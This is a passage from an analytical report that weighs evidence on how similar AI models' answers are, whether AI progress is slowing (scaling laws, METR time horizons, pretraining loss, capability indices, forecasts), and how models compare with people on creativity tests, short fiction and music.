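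These numbers are less striking when the comparison is better matched. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, most of them to different requests, which they describe as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they were on the same subject in a similar style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs of answers to the same request in general did so two to three times as often, so shared subject and style don't explain all of the similarity.

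Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted the answers by idea. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve subjects they tried, and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

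The trend over time is worrying for anyone who hopes that a mixture of models will supply variety. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models from 12 makers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They asked each for unusual uses of ten everyday objects, a standard creativity test, and also gave it Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests. They then compared models from different makers that had come out at around the same time, using distance, which is 1 minus similarity:

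| Test | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 |
| Everyday open-ended requests | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 |

Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, picking different models to represent each maker, and the distance fell every time. It fell by a large amount on the unusual-uses test, which explicitly asks for original answers. But they collected only one answer per model for each request, and on this test they compared whole lists of uses. Models that had adopted the same length and layout of list could look more alike even if their ideas had not converged. The study also didn't compare models with people, so while it shows that models are becoming more alike, it doesn't show that they are less varied than people.

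Both results concern the content of answers rather than their quality, so a similarity of 0.8 can't simply be used as ρ in the formula. Quality could be more correlated than content, because two different ideas can be equally poor, or less correlated, because one writer can handle the same idea better than another.

### One model against a group of people

An earlier experiment measured quality and found a result more favourable to copying. In *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans* (2024), Sun, Yuan and colleagues gave 13 tasks to 467 people in China and to five language models. The tasks included keeping warm on a desert island, improving a bicycle and writing a story from a set of emojis. The people were sitting an admission test for a master's degree, which gave them a reason to try hard, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's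 *New study challenges belief that AI can’t handle creative tasks* (2024). Five judges scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

Sun and colleagues compared each model with a group by mixing ten of the model's answers with those of randomly chosen people and finding the group size at which each side supplied half of the ten best answers. Ten answers from GPT-3.5 matched a group of 8 people, and ten from GPT-4 or Claude matched a group of 10. Beyond the first ten, roughly every two additional answers matched one more person, up to 50 answers, the most they tested this way.

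The number of extra answers needed to match each extra person varied greatly by type of task. It was 0.79 for problem solving, while for creative writing even seven were not enough.

When Sun and colleagues pooled all the human and model answers, people supplied about two thirds of the top answers. This is close to what the exchange rate of two model answers per person predicts. Most tasks had about 235 human participants and up to 250 model answers, so the models would count as roughly 130 people and supply a little over a third of the top answers. The results therefore show no sign that extra answers had stopped helping by that point.

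This doesn't show that the answers were independent. The judges scored each answer separately, so ten versions of one good idea could take all ten top places. Averaging over many tasks could also hide a strong correlation, because a model whose answers are all good on one task and all bad on the next would still supply a fair share of the top answers overall. Sun and colleagues found that people's answers were less alike than the models' on every task. They thought AI was unlikely to supply the best ideas in an effort that pools thousands of people, such as science. They were writing about models from spring 2023, which are now far behind the best.

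The people in this experiment also worked alone, so it can't measure what humanity can do together, when people argue over ideas, test them and pass them on. Sun and colleagues note that people who brainstorm separately usually produce more and better ideas than groups do, so interaction does not always help.

### Making the copies less alike

The simplest remedy is to raise the model's temperature. Sun and colleagues found that this made answers more varied but not consistently more creative.

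Rewording the request has a larger effect on how varied the answers look. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective one more than tripled one measure of the answers' spread and reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Much of the extra variety may therefore have been in the answers' phrasing, although the new answers were also harder to sort into ideas, which makes the count less reliable.

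Another approach is to let the model see its earlier attempts. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) compared separate attempts with asking for a whole list at once, and with asking for one answer at a time while showing the model its earlier ones. Both alternatives gave more varied answers of similar quality. They are also closer to how researchers work, since researchers can see what others have tried and do something else.

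Developers could also train models to give more varied responses by default. Jiang and colleagues favour this as part of the solution because users would not have to do anything. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the idea to tasks with checkable answers, using training that aims to make repeated attempts fail for different reasons. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues gave no evidence that changing the training reduces sameness, so it is unclear how much this approach could help with open-ended work.

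More variety can also make the typical attempt worse. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, ran a model eight times on each of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and took a vote on the answer. With the same instructions for every attempt, the model solved 39.3 problems on average. With the attempts split equally among four strategies, it solved 38. No mixture of strategies reliably beat using the same instructions throughout, because the alternative strategies were weaker and random variation already made the attempts differ. A smaller model, also given eight attempts, solved 31, a much larger difference than any change of instructions made.

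Nitarach's best vote solved 42 problems, though about 45 or 46 had a correct answer among twenty attempts. On the other three or four, the model produced the right answer at least once, but a more common wrong answer could outvote it.

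## Whether progress is slowing

If copying a system adds little, AI can match humanity as a whole only if individual systems keep improving. Researchers measure this improvement by test scores, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and pretraining loss. These measures can show that progress has slowed or sped up, but they don't reliably indicate whether it will reach a ceiling.

### Why a curve doesn't show its own ceiling

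Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve, which mathematicians call logistic. It starts out almost exactly like exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals. Halfway to the ceiling it reaches a turning point, and after that it levels off. If K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t the time since the turning point, the two curves are:

exponential = K × e^(rt)

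logistic = K × e^(rt) ÷ (1 + e^(rt))

Dividing the second by the first gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^(rt)), which equals 1 minus the fraction of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. The logistic curve is therefore below the exponential by exactly that fraction:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Doubling times left before the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
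| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A 10% gap is easy to miss in noisy data, yet by then the turning point is only about three doublings away. It is also easy to mistake a few disappointing results in a row for the start of a slowdown.

The choice of scale adds to the difficulty. Chalmers's remark that growth can be explosive on one measure and not on another applies equally to slowing. Suppose that a system's chance of making a mistake at each step of a job halves every year:

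| Year | Chance of a mistake | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Average steps per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 25 points | 4 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 8 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 93.75% | 6.25 points | 16 |

Each year, accuracy improves by less, but the average number of steps between mistakes doubles. Progress would therefore seem to be slowing to a person who wants quick answers, and speeding up to one who wants to hand over a week's work.

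Scores on any test with a top mark must also flatten eventually. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that developers long used to compare language models. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Scores flattened because models had few valid questions left to improve on, so the flattening isn't evidence about the models' limits.

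### The scaling law and its floor

Pretraining loss has a floor but no maximum score of this kind. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate the loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. Researchers average the loss over every word in a test text and also call the result log-perplexity.

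The scaling law of 2020 describes how this number falls as developers add resources. CoRecursive, a programming podcast, reproduces the original plots, in which loss falls as a power of the computing power, the data and the size of the network. With a floor included, the law for computing power C has the form:

loss = floor + A × C^(−0.05)

A is a constant, and 0.05 stands for the small exponents typical of language models. Doubling the computing power multiplies the second term by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Ten times as much computing power cuts the term by 11%, and halving the term takes about a million times as much. Even the 1,000-fold growth in effective compute that Suleyman expects by the end of 2028 would cut it by only 29%.

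These are steeply diminishing returns, but only in the loss. The floor exists because writing is partly unpredictable. No reader, however intelligent, can be sure what word follows "She named the dog". A model at the floor would assign each name its exact probability and still often guess wrong. The floor therefore limits how well any system can predict what people will write, but not how well it can write or reason. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero surpassed people at Go without learning to predict their moves.

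A small drop in loss can also accompany a large gain in ability. Suppose one word in every thousand depends on a difficult deduction, such as the murderer's name at the end of a detective story. A model that raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 90% in each of those places has learned to solve the mysteries, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045.

### The wall of 2024

Late in 2024, news reports suggested that AI progress was hitting a wall because bigger pretraining runs were bringing smaller improvements. OpenAI's own figures, released two years later, partly support those reports. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

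Progress continued by another route, "reasoning models", which get much more training by reward and write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI tracks the effect with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. The points have no natural meaning. Epoch assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and scores other models relative to those two.

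| Leading model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The reports of a wall therefore appeared just as the measured rate of progress was more than doubling. The last score in the table comes from Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026. Starting from o1-mini's score of 137, a rise of 14 points a year would have reached about 167 by then, so Claude Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of the trend.

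Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index Epoch built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reward training at such restricted conditions. If so, part of the acceleration comes from models getting much better at the kinds of work developers chose to train them for.

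The top score can also hide differences between companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that dates from 2024, that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, at different times, perhaps because each adopted large-scale reward training at a different time. On this reading, the second acceleration was the same change happening later at another company, and nobody should expect the pace to keep doubling.

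The people who reported a wall correctly identified a stall in one company's pretraining, but they were wrong to expect AI progress as a whole to stall with it, because developers had a second way of improving the models.

### An S-curve in the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum score. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4's horizon as about four minutes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

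METR's method assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the time t that a task takes a person and on the model's horizon h:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon doubles from 15 minutes to 30 minutes and so on up to four hours, the success rate on a one-hour task goes from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. Steady doubling of the horizon therefore produces an S-curve on any single task, and a flattening score on one test is exactly what continued exponential growth would look like.

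Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the horizon itself was following an S-curve. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models from METR's data, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve because of how it counts errors. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted the logarithms. On the raw scale, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, which adds 144 to the sum of squared errors. A 100% error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon adds only 16. The last few models therefore determine most of the fit. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't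 fair and that they judged the curves only on the data used to fit them.

Later results count heavily against this curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so the fit implies that the horizon could never exceed twice its level of June 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Even at the original pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown more than fivefold since June 2025.

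Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model that pretraining produces and one for reasoning:

horizon ∝ base ability × (1 + a constant × reasoning ability)

Their fit puts the turning point of the base curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. They prove, for a simplified version, that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows roughly exponentially until the last curve turns, then levels off. An exponential trend in AI could therefore come from a series of methods that each run out but are replaced in time by new ones, and growth would end when new methods stopped arriving.

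This second model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so only a few months of later results have tested it. So far, those results don't favour it. The top score on Epoch's index rose by 12 points between June and November 2026, and base models, which should have been levelling off according to the model, improved quickly that year. But the model predicts a plateau only if there is no further breakthrough, so a defender could always attribute continued growth to a new one. Ge and colleagues say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. They also say data alone can't rule out either curve.

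METR's trend is less sensitive to errors in how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in these times. Some tasks had only a few human attempts, and METR had estimated the times for others because nobody had completed them. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a large systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

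The November update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single round of tests, so they show that models are weak at these tasks, not that their improvement is slowing. They still limit what anyone can conclude from the trend in software.

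### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. He considers progress in prediction the key to understanding advances in AI, and wants companies to use loss in shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next word, or part of a word, a probability of 40%. More recent models have losses below 0.8. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

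For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

This is surprising because the scaling law predicts smaller and smaller improvements when effective compute grows at a steady rate. With the exponent of 0.05 and a floor of zero, a fall of 0.022 a year from GPT-4's level would require effective compute to grow roughly 1.6-fold a year, while a fall of 0.156 in one year from a loss of 0.90 would require roughly 45-fold growth. With a floor of 0.4, the second figure would be nearly 1,800-fold. These are not estimates of what OpenAI did, because the exponent for its code may be different. Suleyman's figures imply growth of about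 14-fold a year for the industry, which suggests that OpenAI's loss fell unusually slowly before 2026 and unusually fast afterwards.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by another pseudonymous writer, gives an explanation that fits that pattern. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with a large stock of unused computing power available. A company can catch up like this only once, so the fast rate wouldn't last. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, only that any other explanation has to be better to replace it. Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, in which case the fast rate could continue or increase. We can't tell from the loss figures alone which explanation is right.

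Part of the pattern may also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample is small, but it doubts that Ord's worry is justified. The same post mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to guess, so loss per piece can stay level even while a model gets better at predicting the text. The sample is also entirely code. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the things developers adjust, and a model trained on a larger share of code could do better on this sample without improving as much at anything else.

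### Loss and ability can come apart

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it leaves out the later training by reward. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind this objection, with scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index:

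| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses but differ by 22 points in capability, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates a lower limit on what it will be able to do, but not an upper limit.

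A flat loss curve doesn't show that AI has stopped improving, and the clearest example is the record from 2023 to 2025. A steep fall in loss is also weaker evidence of a leap in ability than it looks. Between February and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell seven times as fast as before, while the top score on Epoch's index rose at about 23 points a year, around 1.7 times the earlier trend. The 1.7 ratio is rough because each score is uncertain by several points.

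Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR suggests a reason for the mismatch. Some models may benefit much more than others from longer outputs, such as thousands of extra words of reasoning. Test scores reflect this difference, but pretraining loss doesn't. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

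Kaplan's post also bears on the supply of computing power. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Recent progress therefore owed more to better methods, and less to scale, than outside estimates implied. That weakens any forecast of a plateau based only on the cost of larger training runs. It also makes future progress harder to predict, because nobody can schedule the discovery of a better method, whereas companies announce data centre plans years ahead.

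### The record of forecasts

Forecasters had access to most of these trends and still expected too little. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies passed that in July, reaching $100 billion.

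Todd expected more progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Since only six percentage points remain, progress on FrontierMath will soon look slow however fast AI improves.

These misses all come from one period when progress sped up. Anyone who extended an older trend would have guessed too low on nearly every question, so the misses are closer to one large error than to many independent ones. Earlier enthusiasts expected too much progress, as Good did when he predicted an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

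Forecasters expect broader ability to come much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

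Todd's results suggest that these dates may be too late, especially since the panel answered before the advances of the following summer and autumn. But he scored predictions about test scores and revenue, which can rise quickly while AI remains weak at some kinds of work. The institute's question requires success in every such occupation, so the hardest one for AI determines the date. Even then, AI would only have to beat a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues, and the best living novelist or mathematician is far better than that.

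## How models compare with people on creative tasks

Most measured progress in AI comes from tasks with right answers. To compare models with people on creative work, researchers have mostly used two short psychological tests designed for people. Both measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas in response to an open question.

### Two tests and what they predict

The Alternate Uses Task asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a brick or a paper clip. Judges count the uses and the different kinds of use, and rate how original each use is. Originality usually means rarity among the people tested, so it varies with time and place. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of using a paper clip to change the card in a phone. Few people thought of this a decade earlier, but by 2021 it was one of the most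 common answers.

Olson and colleagues proposed the Divergent Association Task as a quicker test that needs no judges. People name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Software takes the first seven valid nouns, which leaves room for mistakes, and compares their meanings through lists of numbers, as in the studies of how alike models' answers are. The lists come from a table based on which words appear in similar contexts on the web. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is:

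score = 100 × average over the 21 pairs of (1 − similarity)

| Example answers | Score |
|---|---|
| arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body | 50 |
| bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree | 78 |
| hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin | 95 |

Most people score between 65 and 90, and the test takes them about a minute and a half.

In people, scores on the new test correlate only loosely with other signs of creativity. In one of Olson and colleagues' samples, the correlation was 0.32 with originality on the Alternate Uses Task and 0.23 with skill at finding a word that links two others, such as "neck" for "giraffe" and "scarf". Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even 0.32 means only about 10%. In a McGill University press release that Medical Xpress republished as *People who are more creative can think of ideas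 with greater 'distances'* (2021), Olson said that the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

Scores on divergent thinking tests, including the Alternate Uses Task, also correlate only weakly with other measures of creativity. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, cite a review of many studies that found an average correlation of 0.27. That was higher than for any other personal trait in the review, but it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in those measures.

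Even this loose link may not hold for models. The word table is public, so a simple program could search it for the seven most distant nouns and score at least as high as any person choosing from the same nouns, without having any ideas. Language models don't work like that, but people can also raise their scores with a trick that is unlikely to make them better novelists. According to Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn’t Always Have the Answer* (2026), scores rise sharply when people first pick ten broad categories, such as science and art, and then take one word from each.

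### The average person and the most creative people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task. Each model took the test 500 times. Several models, including GPT-4, scored above the human average, but none reached the average score of the top half of people.

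This result is easy to misread, because the average member of the top half is well above the middle of the whole population. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top groups fall here:

| Group | Share of all people below the group's average |
|---|---|
| Top half | 79% |
| Top quarter | 90% |
| Top tenth | 96% |

A model can therefore score higher than most people and still fall below the average of the top half. GPT-4 did this when the researchers raised its temperature to make its choices more random. Its average score rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of people's scores.

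The gap between the top tenth of people and the models is also partly due to luck. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues selected the top tenth using the same scores they then compared with the models' scores. When Olson and colleagues tested people twice, two weeks apart, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73. People who averaged 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the first test would therefore average about 1.28 on a second, which would put them ahead of 90% of people rather than 96%.

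Luck doesn't explain the whole gap, because people's scores also vary much more widely than models'. In *Human versus Machine Creativity* (2026), Dawei Wang, Shen and Uzzi compared 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses on the same test. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that both groups averaged about 79, but that people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and models' only from 70 to 85. The best human lists therefore beat the best model lists, while the worst human lists scored far below the worst model lists.

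The equal averages look more like a coincidence of which models the team chose than a result of models learning from people, which is Shen's explanation. If the models had matched people's average by imitating them faithfully, their scores would also have had the same spread as people's, and they didn't. Models trained on broadly similar text also differ greatly. Among the 14 that Haase and colleagues tested in early 2025, the weakest scored on average at the 23rd percentile of people and the strongest at the 82nd.

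The choice of human sample matters as much. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* compared GPT-4 with people and reported a human average of 76.95. In a larger and more international sample from 2026, the average was 80.86. A model that scored 79 would rate as more creative than the average person in the first sample but not in the second.

In *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, Qiu and Hu (2025) compared people and models on chains of word associations. A person or model starts from a given word and keeps adding the next word that comes to mind, up to twenty, and the score measures how far apart in meaning the words are. The best models of May 2025 did about as well as a representative sample of American adults but worse than professional actors. Human scores ranged from 0.346 to 0.850, and model scores from 0.689 to 0.825. They ran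 nearly all the models at a temperature of zero, so higher settings might have changed the result.

In a July 2025 draft of their paper, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues call highly creative people's lead over models "a ceiling that current LLMs still fail to surpass". In this report's terms, that lead is a gap between models and the top of the human range, and whether it is also a ceiling depends on whether later models close it.

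### Whether newer models score higher

To see whether models had improved, Haase and colleagues compared their February and March 2025 results with earlier results for GPT-4. Cropley tested GPT-4 on the Divergent Association Task in 2023, before he proposed his mathematical limit on AI creativity.

| Model | Year of test | Average percentile among people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 43.0 |
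| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 74.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2025 | 82.3 |

The University of Essex's press release, *AI creativity may have peaked and could be getting worse* (2025), emphasised GPT-4's decline, but the fall was between two different models. OpenAI replaced GPT-4, which did well on this test, with GPT-4o, which did badly. The best models of 2025 only equalled the GPT-4 of 2023, which is stronger evidence of a plateau.

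On the Alternate Uses Task, average originality rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3.67 for the 2025 models. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison used only five objects, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. All 14 models beat the average person on this test. Only 3 of 1,061 answers (0.28%) were in the top tenth of human performance.

Small changes in the instructions also had large effects on scores. When Haase and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet the name of the Divergent Association Task, its average score rose from the 49th percentile to the 78th. In an early version of *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, Wang's team found that asking models to answer as creative geniuses such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie lowered their scores. A flat trend can therefore reflect the researchers'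 instructions as well as the models' abilities.

These results all come from GPT-4 and other models released by the middle of 2025. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. They asked whether larger models score higher, measuring size by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. If x is the base-10 logarithm of the size in billions of parameters, the equation they fitted to scores on the Divergent Association Task is:

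score = a constant for each model family + 11.37x − 2.87x²

Zhuo and colleagues call this diminishing returns, but in the equation, scores peak at about 96 billion parameters and then fall, so that a model with 2.4 trillion parameters would score almost 6 points below the peak. This decline doesn't show that very large models are less creative, because a curve of this type must turn down somewhere if the x² term is negative, even if the real scores only level off. When the models wrote plot summaries for films, the same kind of equation peaked at about 530 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though leaving those models out did not remove the pattern.

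Their figures suggest that training matters at least as much as size. Mistral's models scored about 12.5 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen models of the same size, a bigger difference than the equation gives for increasing a model from 1 billion to 96 billion parameters. If a developer's choices can change the score this much, a flat trend is weak evidence of a ceiling, especially since developers have little commercial reason to train models to name unrelated words.

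Zhuo and colleagues compared models with the average person, so their study doesn't show whether the models of 2026 now match the most creative people. None of these teams tested a model as recent as Claude Fable 5.2.

### Stories and poems

Finished work is closer to what people mean by creativity. Language models did poorly in early tests of fiction. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which professional writers' stories passed tests of creative writing three to ten times as often as stories by language models.

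A later experiment found that much of this weakness came from how developers had trained the models. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked graduate-trained writers and leading chatbots for passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert and ordinary readers then compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. At first the chatbots had only instructions and examples to go on. The researchers then gave ChatGPT further training on an individual author's complete works and repeated the comparison. An odds ratio above 1 means that the experts favoured the AI passages, and one below 1 means that they favoured the human ones:

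| What experts judged | Instructions and examples only | Further training on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |

After the AI was trained further, experts went from strongly preferring the human writers to preferring the AI. The further training and writing cost a median of $81 per author. The training did not change the network's design, so the shift in preference is good evidence against Cropley's claim that present designs can't reach professional standards.

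The experiment is much weaker evidence that AI can surpass the best writers. The task was to imitate a style that a distinguished author had already invented, which in Boden's terms is exploration rather than transformation. The human competitors were also imitating someone else instead of writing in their own styles. And a 450-word passage doesn't test whether a writer can sustain a plot or develop a character over a novel about two hundred times as long.

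More recent models do well against amateurs even without special training. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. People rated them from 1 to 5 without knowing their source:

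| Quality | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 |

Tutone and colleagues compared the human and AI stories on eleven qualities. Only the differences in elaboration and authenticity were statistically significant, and both favoured the AI. A standard correction for making so many comparisons would probably leave neither significant. The people and the models also wrote from different prompts, which adds some noise. These results suggest that the models of late 2025 wrote short stories about as well as the people who post on such a forum.

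The evidence on poetry is thinner. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that people's haikus ranged more widely in meaning than GPT-4's, but they measured this with software and did not ask readers which poems were better. People's haikus also strayed further from nature, the form's traditional subject, so they may have scored higher partly because they followed the rules less closely.

### Music that few people play

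AI can produce as much music as people do and still attract far fewer listeners. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, but only 1–3% of streams.

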